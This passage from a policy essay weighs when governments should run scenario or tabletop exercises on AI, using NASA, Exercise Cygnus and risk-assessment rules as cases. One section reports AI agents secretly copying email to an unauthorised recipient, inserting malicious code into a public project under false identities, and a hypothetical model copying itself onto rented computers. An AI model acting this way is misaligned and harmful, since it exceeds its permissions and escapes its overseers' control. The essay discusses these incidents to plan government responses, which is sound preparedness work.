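Both reviews come from consultancies, which may gain business when companies' reports look weak, but their findings fit those of Wade and colleagues. The Australian government finalised national guidance on climate scenarios in 2026, according to SLR Consulting's *Key strengths and gaps in Australia's National Climate Scenario Guidance* (2026). Common guidance should make the scenarios easier to compare, but a company could follow it fully without changing what kind of power station it builds or where.

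If a regulator asked AI companies only for a report on their crisis exercises, she could expect formulaic reports. She could also ask each company to name one decision that the exercise changed, or to explain why it changed none. Companies might learn to give formulaic answers to this too, but she could check a claim about a particular budget or product.

### The scenarios that NASA's leaders rejected

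The scenarios that leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected in 2006 had a client and a decision to inform, which many of the Australian ones seem to have lacked. The leaders were used to planning around whatever destination in space the current president favoured, and they wrote their own replacement scenarios on the same basis.

The process broke down because the leaders didn't believe in the original scenarios, which came from outside the leadership, and they would have had to carry out any strategy based on them. The European Environment Agency found that involving decision makers directly makes them take scenarios more seriously. Involvement wasn't enough here, since the leaders were fully involved in writing the second set and used it to confirm what they already thought. They might have done better to keep the original scenarios and test their own plan against them.

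The rejected work still seems to have had an effect. Besides its new alliances with industry, the centre began innovation projects, and its staff picked up the vocabulary of the scenarios. The evidence for this is an "autoethnography", a researcher's study of a group he belongs to. One of its two authors is named González, and a Steven González signed posts on the *JSC Advanced Planning Office Blog* as deputy of the office that produced the scenarios. They are probably the same person, in which case he was describing the eventual success of his own office's project.

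A comparison with NASA's other centres would help show how much the scenarios contributed, because those centres were exposed to the same growth in commercial spaceflight. If centres that hadn't used these scenarios made similar changes at about the same time, the scenarios probably made little difference.

### The pandemic that Britain rehearsed

Britain's preparations for a pandemic are the best-documented case. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and in 2016 the government rehearsed one in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country couldn't cope with a severe pandemic, a little over three years before Covid-19 arrived.

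*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) presented the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first findings to Parliament. The Inquiry had gathered more than 200 witness statements and heard from 68 witnesses, according to NHS Providers (2024), and it concluded that planning for influenza had not prepared the country for Covid-19. It also warned that no lessons were learnt from Exercise Cygnus, as reported in The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

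Some councils may never have seen the findings they needed to prepare their care homes. Peters's article *Lloyd*, in the local government magazine The MJ, reports evidence to the Inquiry that central government had kept the lessons of Cygnus secret from local authorities.

The scenario was also too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations didn't allow for people who spread the disease without symptoms. The effect of that omission is easy to calculate. Suppose that each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, that everyone with symptoms isolates at once, and that a share s of infections comes from people without symptoms. The number of new infections per case is then

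R = 2.5 × s

If s is 10 per cent, R is 0.25 and the outbreak soon dies out. If s is 50 per cent, R is 1.25 and the outbreak keeps growing even though every sick person stays at home. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government facing the second disease needs mass testing or wider restrictions. Planners who had written a scenario for each disease would have seen that need before 2020.

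British planners had another reason not to check whether they had a plan to stop a pandemic. The Independent reports that they assumed some illness and death was inevitable, so they concentrated on coping with the effects and gave no thought to suppression. An exercise that begins with the virus already everywhere can't reveal that there is no plan to stop it.

These two failures need different remedies. If ministers had acted on everything Cygnus found, hospitals would probably have had more capacity, but the government might still have lacked a plan for tracing people without symptoms. A better scenario would have achieved nothing if ministers had not acted on its findings either.

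The Inquiry proposed a remedy for each problem. It wanted experts from outside government to challenge official plans and widen the thinking, according to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. It recommended that each government publish the findings of a pandemic exercise within three months and a plan with specific steps within six, to help ensure they were acted on. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* adds that a single online archive would hold all the reports and plans. The Inquiry also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness, according to its press release.

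The proposals would set a deadline and make later checks easier, but they would not provide money, so a government could publish an excellent plan on time without funding any of it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gave governments six months to respond to its own recommendations, and its *About this module* records an update in January 2025, after the responses had arrived. But governments only promise action in their responses, and the Inquiry has said it will monitor progress only during its own lifetime, according to its *Report and Recommendations In Brief*. Robertson, a commentator on the report, feared that the recommendations would themselves become "key learnings", officials' phrase for the results of earlier simulations that they published but did not implement.

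### How the rules can exclude AI

Influenza at least had a place in Britain's formal planning. The National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public risk register, ranks risks by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. Their sources date from 2018 and 2021, so the rules may have changed since.

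A two-year horizon is too short when preparation takes longer than that. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI could arrive in five years, and passing a law and hiring a team to enforce it would take three. Planners would need to begin within two years, but the risk wouldn't enter the assessment for three. They would start at least a year late even if everyone predicted the date correctly.

The likelihood floor can also exclude a risk because analysts have described it in more detail. Suppose they put the chance of a rogue-AI emergency at one in 20,000 a year, which is above the floor, and then describe eight equally likely ways it could happen. Each has a likelihood of one in 160,000 a year, which is below the floor. If assessors apply the floor to each one separately, they exclude all eight, even though the overall danger hasn't changed. Assessors can avoid this by applying the floor to the combined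 likelihood.

Deep uncertainty makes this harder. If one expert puts the probability of a risk at one in 100 and another puts it at one in a million, whether the risk is included depends on which of them the assessors ask. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put extreme AI risks well above the probability floor, so a lack of suitable forecasts may matter less than reluctance to rely on them.

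Without such limits, officials would have to plan for every imaginable disaster, and the assessment would be useless for deciding which emergency supplies to buy this year. But the limits do harm when no other process covers what they exclude. The British government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. That classification suits gradual job losses but not an AI agent that spreads through hospital networks overnight.

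Mengesha and colleagues suggest that AI emergencies could also enter government planning through the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the country could respond to many kinds of emergency and covered 23 capabilities in 2026. An official could ask how each capability would work in an AI emergency without estimating when one would occur. But nobody is formally responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across departments. The researchers believe that AI scenarios go unused largely because nothing turns them into a list of what government must be able to do. They had an interest in that diagnosis because they were proposing a method for producing such a list, but the lack of anyone responsible is a problem whichever method the government chooses.

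A place in formal planning wouldn't be enough either. Influenza topped the register for 12 years, and the country still wasn't ready.

### Tracing recommendations from AI exercises

An AI exercise leads most directly to action when its organiser can act on the results itself, as CISA did with its playbook. RAND's recommendations depend on someone else to find the money and hire the staff.

Even when a government does what an exercise recommended, the exercise may not be the reason. For example, players in RAND's European games found that governments depend on AI developers for information, but RAND published that finding months after California's reporting law took effect, so the published finding can't have prompted the law. Popular recommendations are especially hard to trace, because researchers, campaigners and officials may all have been making them for years.

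Showing convincingly that an exercise changed what an institution did requires documents from before and after it. The link would be fairly strong if a ministry's draft budget had no money for AI evaluation, the exercise exposed the gap, and the next draft included €5 million with a note citing the exercise. It would be stronger still if a similar ministry that had not taken part left its budget unchanged. A minister's speech praising the exercise is much weaker evidence, because a minister can praise an exercise without acting on it.

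Organisers can make this easier by keeping a public list of their recommendations, with the named owner, date and current status of each. The list should include the recommendations that officials rejected, and why. A ministry may have been right to reject a poor recommendation, so a high rate of adoption isn't always a good sign.

### Whether contacts and new ideas are enough

Many organisers would object that participants benefit from an exercise even if nobody adopts its recommendations. The European Environment Agency partly supports this view. It found that the main effects of scenario work, such as greater awareness and a fresh look at old assumptions, often come more from the process than from the published report. One of its examples is the Californian water agency whose plan RAND tested. Over a series of workshops, managers and local stakeholders came to understand climate change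 better and changed their views on how to respond. The agency later changed its plan too.

Contacts can also be valuable in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, officials built the networks they needed during the crisis rather than before it. An official who already knows whom to call at an AI company might save hours.

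But a sponsor can claim these benefits after almost any exercise, since people who spend a day together will have met and will usually say they learned something. The claim needs a test it could fail. To check whether participants gained useful contacts, an organiser could wait a year, telephone them without warning, ask them to reach the right person at a named AI company, and compare their times with those of colleagues who had never attended. If both groups took 40 minutes, the exercise had not produced useful contacts.

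Contacts also fade as people change jobs. If a quarter of staff leave their posts each year, the share still in post after three years is

0.75³ ≈ 0.42

A contact lasts only if both people stay in their posts, so if they leave independently, about 0.42² ≈ 0.18 of the original pairs will remain. A government that relied on an exercise every three years to maintain its network would lose more than four-fifths of those contacts between exercises. A duty telephone number assigned to a post rather than a person would last longer.

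Changes in thinking are harder to test, but organisers can do more than ask participants whether the exercise changed theirs. When more officials apply than an exercise can hold, organisers can choose at random who attends first and who waits. Six months later, independent readers could compare the advice both groups have written in their ordinary work, without knowing who had attended. They would look for specific differences, such as whether an official considers more than one future or says what would change her recommendation. If the readers can't tell the groups apart, the exercise hasn't noticeably changed the advice ministers receive.

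## How to decide whether to run, postpone or replace an exercise

Organisers can rarely prove afterwards that an exercise changed anything, so they should turn down weak proposals before planning starts. Howard Foard, who runs wargames and exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, first asks clients why they want a tabletop exercise. According to Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Foard wants a specific problem to test, such as a weak plan for communicating in a crisis, and objectives he can measure. Brian Donohue, a security researcher quoted in the same article, thinks that most people run an exercise because they heard it was a good idea, and that they end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

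### Five questions, in order

Officials can expand Foard's question into five. If the answer to any of them is no, they should postpone the exercise, drop it or use another method.

| Question | If the answer is no | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a decision with an owner and a date? | Postpone until there is | Published advice for the owner, inference for the date |
| 2. Does the best option depend on how an open question is answered? | Take the best option now | Published criteria |
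| 3. Is enough known to describe how each future comes about? | Study the causes first | Inferred from the weaknesses of existing AI scenarios |
| 4. Can the result arrive in time? | Run something shorter, or decide without it | Inferred from how long past projects took |
| 5. Would an exercise teach more for the money than a forecast, a capability test or legal analysis? | Use the cheaper method | Inferred from what past exercises could and couldn't find out |

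Nobody has tested the whole list or shown that institutions choose better by following it. The order of the questions is also a matter of judgement. It makes sense to ask about ownership first because officials can usually answer that question with a phone call, while the question about causes may take weeks of reading.

An exercise needs an owner because somebody has to be able to use the result. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, advises writing scenarios for the people whose decisions they will inform, rather than for a topic or an organisation in general. It also warns that managers easily put scenarios aside if the work isn't part of their existing planning. The article doesn't list a decision date among its criteria, but one of its two cases shows why having one helps. Unum Limited, a British insurer, had to give its board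 a draft strategy in May 2025. Its planners started in January and had scenarios ready in March, early enough to test the strategy against them. Managers from the companies in both cases helped to write the article, so it may overstate the method's benefits.

To find out whether an open question matters, officials can list the assumptions behind their current plan, which Ramirez and colleagues call the "ghost scenario". Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviewed its senior managers and found 15 such assumptions, many of them about supplies of raw materials. Officials can then ask what they would do differently if each assumption were wrong, and leave out any that wouldn't change their actions. Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies in a similar way. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if advanced AI arrives soon, so an exercise could help a government decide on them.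 It would help much less with deciding whether to hire AI evaluators.

Organisers can apply this filter too strictly. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered such futures unlikely. A government deciding whether to restrict these models would also need to consider those futures, because a restriction would do the most damage in them.

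A subject can be too poorly understood for a scenario set and still suit a tabletop exercise. The writers of a scenario set have to explain how each future comes about, which is impossible when nobody can list the possible outcomes. The organisers of a tabletop exercise can invent the cause, because they are testing their own institution's response. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, use the case of a model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it, without knowing why the model did it.

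Lack of time rules out more exercises than organisers might expect. Ramirez and colleagues say that managers can wait six months or more for useful insights from scenario planning, and the Centre for Future Generations worked on its AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Fazer had a first set of scenarios within about two months. It used AI to help with research and drafting, which it estimated halved the time needed to produce the written scenarios and videos. A ministry with a vote in three weeks does not have time for even an exercise as fast as Fazer's.

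Comparing an exercise with other methods comes last because officials first need to know exactly what they want to find out. If they need a probability, they should ask forecasters. If they want to know whether an AI model can break into a hospital network, they should test the model. A lawyer can tell them whether an agency may order a shutdown. An exercise is worth considering when several people each know part of the answer.

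### Putting rough numbers on an exercise

Officials can also estimate what an exercise is worth compared with making the decision without it:

V = (chance of a better choice × gain) − (chance of a worse choice × loss) − cost − cost of delay

In this example, which uses invented figures, a ministry is about to choose between two policies, and the right choice is worth $20 million more than the wrong one. An exercise would cost $300,000, including staff time. The organisers think it has a 10 per cent chance of moving the ministry from the wrong policy to the right one and a 3 per cent chance of doing the reverse.

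| Situation | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| The minister will use the result, and nothing has to wait | 10% × 20 − 3% × 20 − 0.3 | +1.1 |
| No decision-maker is attached | 1% × 20 − 0% × 20 − 0.3 | −0.1 |
| The minister will use the result, but action waits for it | 10% × 20 − 3% × 20 − 0.3 − 2 | −0.9 |

Without a decision-maker, the exercise can do little harm or good, because nobody acts on its findings, but the ministry still has to pay for it. In the last row, the exercise is as informative as in the first, but the loss from waiting for it exceeds the value of the information.

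Sponsors often leave out the chance of a worse choice. The experiments on freight experts and political forecasters suggest that it is above zero.

The result depends on guesses, so the break-even point may be more useful than V. With $20 million at stake, no delay and a cost of $0.3 million, the exercise pays for itself if it is only 1.5 percentage points more likely to improve the choice than to spoil it. If only $2 million were at stake, the difference would have to be 15 points, more than twice the 7 points in the example.

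A positive V doesn't justify an exercise if another method would do better. Suppose a legal opinion costs $0.05 million and has an 8 per cent chance of improving the choice and a 1 per cent chance of making it worse. Its value is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.05, or $1.35 million, so the ministry should get the legal opinion first. It can then re-estimate what an exercise would add, which may be very little.

Organisers most need to check their guess about how likely the exercise is to lead to a better choice. They can do this by asking the minister, before the exercise, to write down what she would choose today and what she would have to learn to change her mind. If she can't think of anything, the chance of a better choice is close to zero. A government that kept these notes for several years could count how often its exercises changed a decision and base its estimates on that count.

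### When an AI agent gets into a government system

A tabletop exercise looks worthwhile now for the narrow question of who must be told, and who may act, when an AI agent breaches a government system.

The Medicare case shows that such breaches happen and that the affected government may be among the last to know. *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers also found failed attempts to hack government websites in North America. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

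The UK AI Security Institute has seen similar behaviour in tests. In July, agents it was evaluating took unauthorised action outside the test in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure how often products on sale misbehave. Officials could still base an exercise on these runs instead of inventing an exotic plot.

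The government also has to decide what to tell departments to do about such incidents. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling them, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The practices include drills and channels for reporting incidents, but they are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents. A benefits office that finds somebody else's agent in its records still needs instructions from its own government. The head of the national cyber security agency could be responsible for the decision and for sending the instructions to every department by a set date, say in March.

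The best instructions depend on things nobody knows yet. Under the American practices, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the practices treat its actions as instructed, so the event is primarily an ordinary cyberattack. An official who finds an agent in a database can't tell which has happened. If control incidents go to one office and cyberattacks to another, she won't know whom to call until investigators have finished, which might take weeks. A single phone number for both would solve that problem, but might overwhelm the people answering it. Requiring reports of every near miss would be sensible if there were ten a year, but useless if there were ten thousand.

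The government should ask a lawyer first, because a legal opinion can establish which agency may disconnect an agent or demand records from its developer. But it can't show whether people would know what to do. In late October 2026, an intruder got into databases at the US Department of Agriculture. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead there, said he struggled to find the right contacts because some of the people he used to work with had left, according to MeriTalk's *USDA Official*. MeriTalk doesn't say that an AI agent was involved, but the response to a breach by one could fail for the same reason. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that AI can leave organisations less time to respond and make it harder to tell who is responsible. It advises them to test how they would escalate an incident.

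The organisers should let the players discover the breach for themselves, which RAND's games don't do. The exercise could start with an email from a foreign AI company to a department's general enquiries address, or with a log entry that a junior technician doesn't understand. After two hours, the organisers would know how far the warning had travelled. They could then write a single page listing who calls whom, who may disconnect what, and who has to close each gap.

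AI companies should take part, because they will often be the ones phoning the government. Some are already rehearsing, but apparently for a political backlash. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relies on reporting by Axios, says that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the public and Washington to turn against them after a disaster. A government would gain more from an exercise that practises the first phone call with them.

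### When a law with a fixed start date needs staff

Suppose a national regulator must start enforcing the EU's duties for high-risk AI on 2 December 2027 and has no staff to do it. The exercise passes the first question because the task has an owner and a date. It fails the second because the regulator needs trained staff whether AI improves quickly or slowly. The regulator therefore needs a project plan instead of a scenario exercise.

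The plan can be simple. If approving the posts takes two months, recruitment four and the new staff's notice periods three, the regulator has to begin nine months ahead, by 2 March 2027. Each month spent on a scenario workshop before then takes time away from recruitment.

The regulator will still be unsure how many people to hire. If it expects 200 reports a year and each takes three days to examine, it has 600 days of work, enough for three people working 200 days each. If 1,000 reports arrive, it needs 15 people. It can plan for that range without a scenario exercise about 2035. It can narrow the range by asking the companies how many systems they plan to register, or by consulting forecasters. It could also hire three people and arrange to borrow more from another agency.

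The start date might be delayed again, as it was in July 2026. If the regulator has hired on time, it will have paid some salaries early, but the staff can use the extra time to write guidance. If it has put off hiring in the hope of a delay that doesn't come, nobody will be there to enforce the law. Hiring on time is better unless a delay is very likely or the staff are very expensive. Once the team exists, its manager might spend an afternoon having it process an invented report. This would be useful training, but it has no bearing on whether to hire the team.

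### How to share wealth if AI replaces most work

People who expect AI to do most paid work often want governments to plan now for sharing the proceeds. If wages and the income tax on them shrank, a government might tax profits more heavily, buy shares in AI companies on behalf of its citizens, or pay everyone an income. These choices could matter more than anything else in AI policy, but it is much less clear whether officials should hold an exercise on them now.

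An exercise on how to share wealth in a world without work fails the first question in most countries, because nobody there has to decide this year. It easily passes the second. A tax on AI developers' profits would raise a great deal if the companies were based at home but very little if they were abroad, and it would miss most of the money if the profits went to chip makers or landlords. The third question is harder. Economists can describe how a profits tax works, but nobody knows how people would vote or spend their days if few of them had jobs.

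The same open question can justify an exercise when the decision is narrower. Unum Limited sells insurance and other benefits through employers, so its business depends on how many people have jobs. Its scenarios for 2040 differed in whether AI mostly displaced workers or created skilled jobs, and in how far the government intervened in the labour market. Unum could no more know the answer than a finance ministry can, but it still had to write a strategy.

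A finance ministry could find a narrow decision of its own. If it is about to reform unemployment insurance, for example, it has to decide whether contributions should still come from payrolls. An exercise on that decision could pass all five questions. The dispute is about exercises on the broad question that aren't tied to such a decision.

### Should governments start before there is a decision?

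The case for starting early draws on the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer before it is widespread, but at that stage nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, too many people and companies depend on the technology for a government to change it easily. For instance, a government could have taken a stake in a small AI company for little money, but it would have had to guess which company to choose. Once it is clear which companies are profitable, a stake is very expensive and the owners have good lawyers to oppose the government.

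Those who expect AGI within a few years conclude that governments can't wait. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect it within one to four years, and they see this as a reason for urgency because institutions take years to build. They also point out that retraining and unemployment insurance rest on the assumption that displaced workers will find comparable jobs. If AI quickly took over a wide range of office work, those jobs might never appear. The government would then need a different system for supporting people, which would be hard to design during a crisis. A first session needs only a room and a day of 15 officials' time, which seems worth spending to start planning early.

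Others expect AI to spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who compare it to electricity, think the main economic changes will take decades. If they are right, governments will see wages and profits shift in the statistics long before most work disappears. Governments can then design taxes based on the actual economy, whereas officials who design them now will probably have to start again.

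One objection to starting early doesn't depend on slow progress. The first description of a problem can be hard to get rid of. Mengesha and colleagues report that the American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s, most of them about terrorism, kept shaping the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. If the first session on AI and wealth compares a robot tax with a universal income, later teams may start from those two options and never consider public ownership.

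People can also come to treat details invented for an exercise as findings. A facilitator might make up a 12 per cent levy on AI profits to prompt discussion, and two years later it could appear in a briefing as "the levy examined in the 2026 exercise". Good presentation makes this more likely. Unum's planners used AI to make three-minute videos of British life in 2040. Ramirez and colleagues praise the videos as a powerful way to engage executives, but their vividness is not evidence that the assumptions behind them were right.

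Officials' time is also scarce. Few of them understand both tax and welfare, and the ministry needs those few for this year's reforms. A day of their time costs little in salaries, but spending it on an exercise may leave a lot of other work unfinished.

Sarma and colleagues describe a related argument about preparation in general. One side says governments should plan for AGI soon, because being unprepared would be a disaster and preparing too early would only waste some money. The other side replies that premature action has harms that are easy to overlook, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow or research that nobody pursues, and that the fear of disaster can justify almost any amount of caution. This reply is stronger against early laws than against early exercises, because a workshop imposes no rules.

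Much of the disagreement is about how much warning governments will get. Let L be the number of years it takes to build a new system of taxes and payments, and W the number of years between clear evidence that the system is needed and the date when people need it. If W is larger than L, the government can wait for the evidence; otherwise, it has to start L − W years before the evidence is clear. Suppose L is six years. Someone who expects slow diffusion might put W at 15 and conclude that the government can wait. Someone who expects a sudden change might put W at two, in which case the government would have to start four years before the evidence is clear.

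Very short timelines can weaken the case for an exercise. If most work will disappear within two years, a six-year project would finish too late. Sarma and colleagues accept that this is true of many of the preparations they recommend. In that case, the government would do better to find out how much money it could send people through its existing systems. Early exercises on a new system make most sense for people who expect most work to disappear in perhaps five to ten years.

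The low cost of a first session is a weaker reason to run it than it seems, because the session could also make the eventual choice worse. Take the $20 million decision again, and suppose the session costs $0.02 million. If it has a 1 per cent chance of improving the choice and no chance of spoiling it, V is 0.2 − 0.02, or +$0.18 million. If it also has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the choice, because a bad early idea sticks, V is −$0.02 million. In reality, a large part of a country's income would be at stake, so the cost of the session would hardly matter. The session's value would depend on whether early sessions are more likely to improve later decisions or to spoil them, and there is no good evidence on that.

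Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A one-day session for tax and welfare analysts is easy to correct if it ends in a list of things to study and the organisers put an expiry date on the notes. A cabinet exercise that ends with ministers endorsing a plan is much harder to reverse. So the analysts' session seems defensible now, even for people who expect slow AI progress, while the cabinet exercise is premature in any country with no decision for it to inform.

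Some useful steps don't need an exercise. A finance ministry can find out whether it has the bank details to pay every adult within a month. It can also start publishing figures on how much of the profit from AI is taxable at home. Both steps would help whether most jobs disappeared in 2032 or 2070, and would make a later exercise better informed.

### When to repeat an exercise and when to stop

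A postponed exercise needs a date or an event that prompts someone to ask the five questions again, or it will be forgotten. For the wealth question, the event might be the start of a tax review, or a fall of three percentage points in the share of national income that goes to wages. Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend reviewing scenarios already in use at agreed signposts.

Whether to repeat an exercise depends on what it was for. People who need to practise a skill have good reason to do so regularly, as NATO does with its yearly cyber defence exercise. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that about 1,800 people from 34 countries took part in the latest one. Teams defended digital versions of their own countries instead of the imaginary ally used in previous exercises. Ireland chose to work on its energy sector because the electricity company ESB had sent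 a record 18 people. The virtual grid of one of the two Irish teams was in trouble for 10 or 15 minutes. Next year's organisers can compare that time with a new one, though a faster recovery wouldn't prove that the real grid was safer.

A policy exercise is different, because its players are trying to learn something and not to get faster. After one run, the easy discoveries have gone. Suppose that the chance of improving the $20 million choice falls from 10 per cent to 2, and the chance of spoiling it from 3 per cent to 1. The value of a second run at the same price is then

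V = 2% × 20 − 1% × 20 − 0.3 = −0.1

A second run can still be worthwhile with different players, or once the government has made changes. If the first exercise on AI agents led to a new duty telephone number, a second could show whether anybody uses it. Heavy staff losses, like those at the Department of Agriculture, are another good reason to repeat an exercise. A new law or kind of AI system could also make the earlier answers wrong. If none of these things has changed, a scheduled date is a poor reason to hold the exercise again.

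Before starting a series of exercises, organisers can decide when to end it. They might end a series of drills once the right official has answered within 20 minutes in two unannounced tests, and resume it if many staff leave. For exercises on a policy question, they could stop when two groups in a row have raised nothing that the decision-maker would act on. They should stop once the decision has been made, unless the decision-maker is willing to reopen it.

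A series of exercises may be hardest to end when it keeps producing the same correct finding. If three exercises have shown that no agency has the legal authority to disconnect a rogue AI agent's server, the government should cancel the fourth and have a lawyer draft a provision granting that authority.
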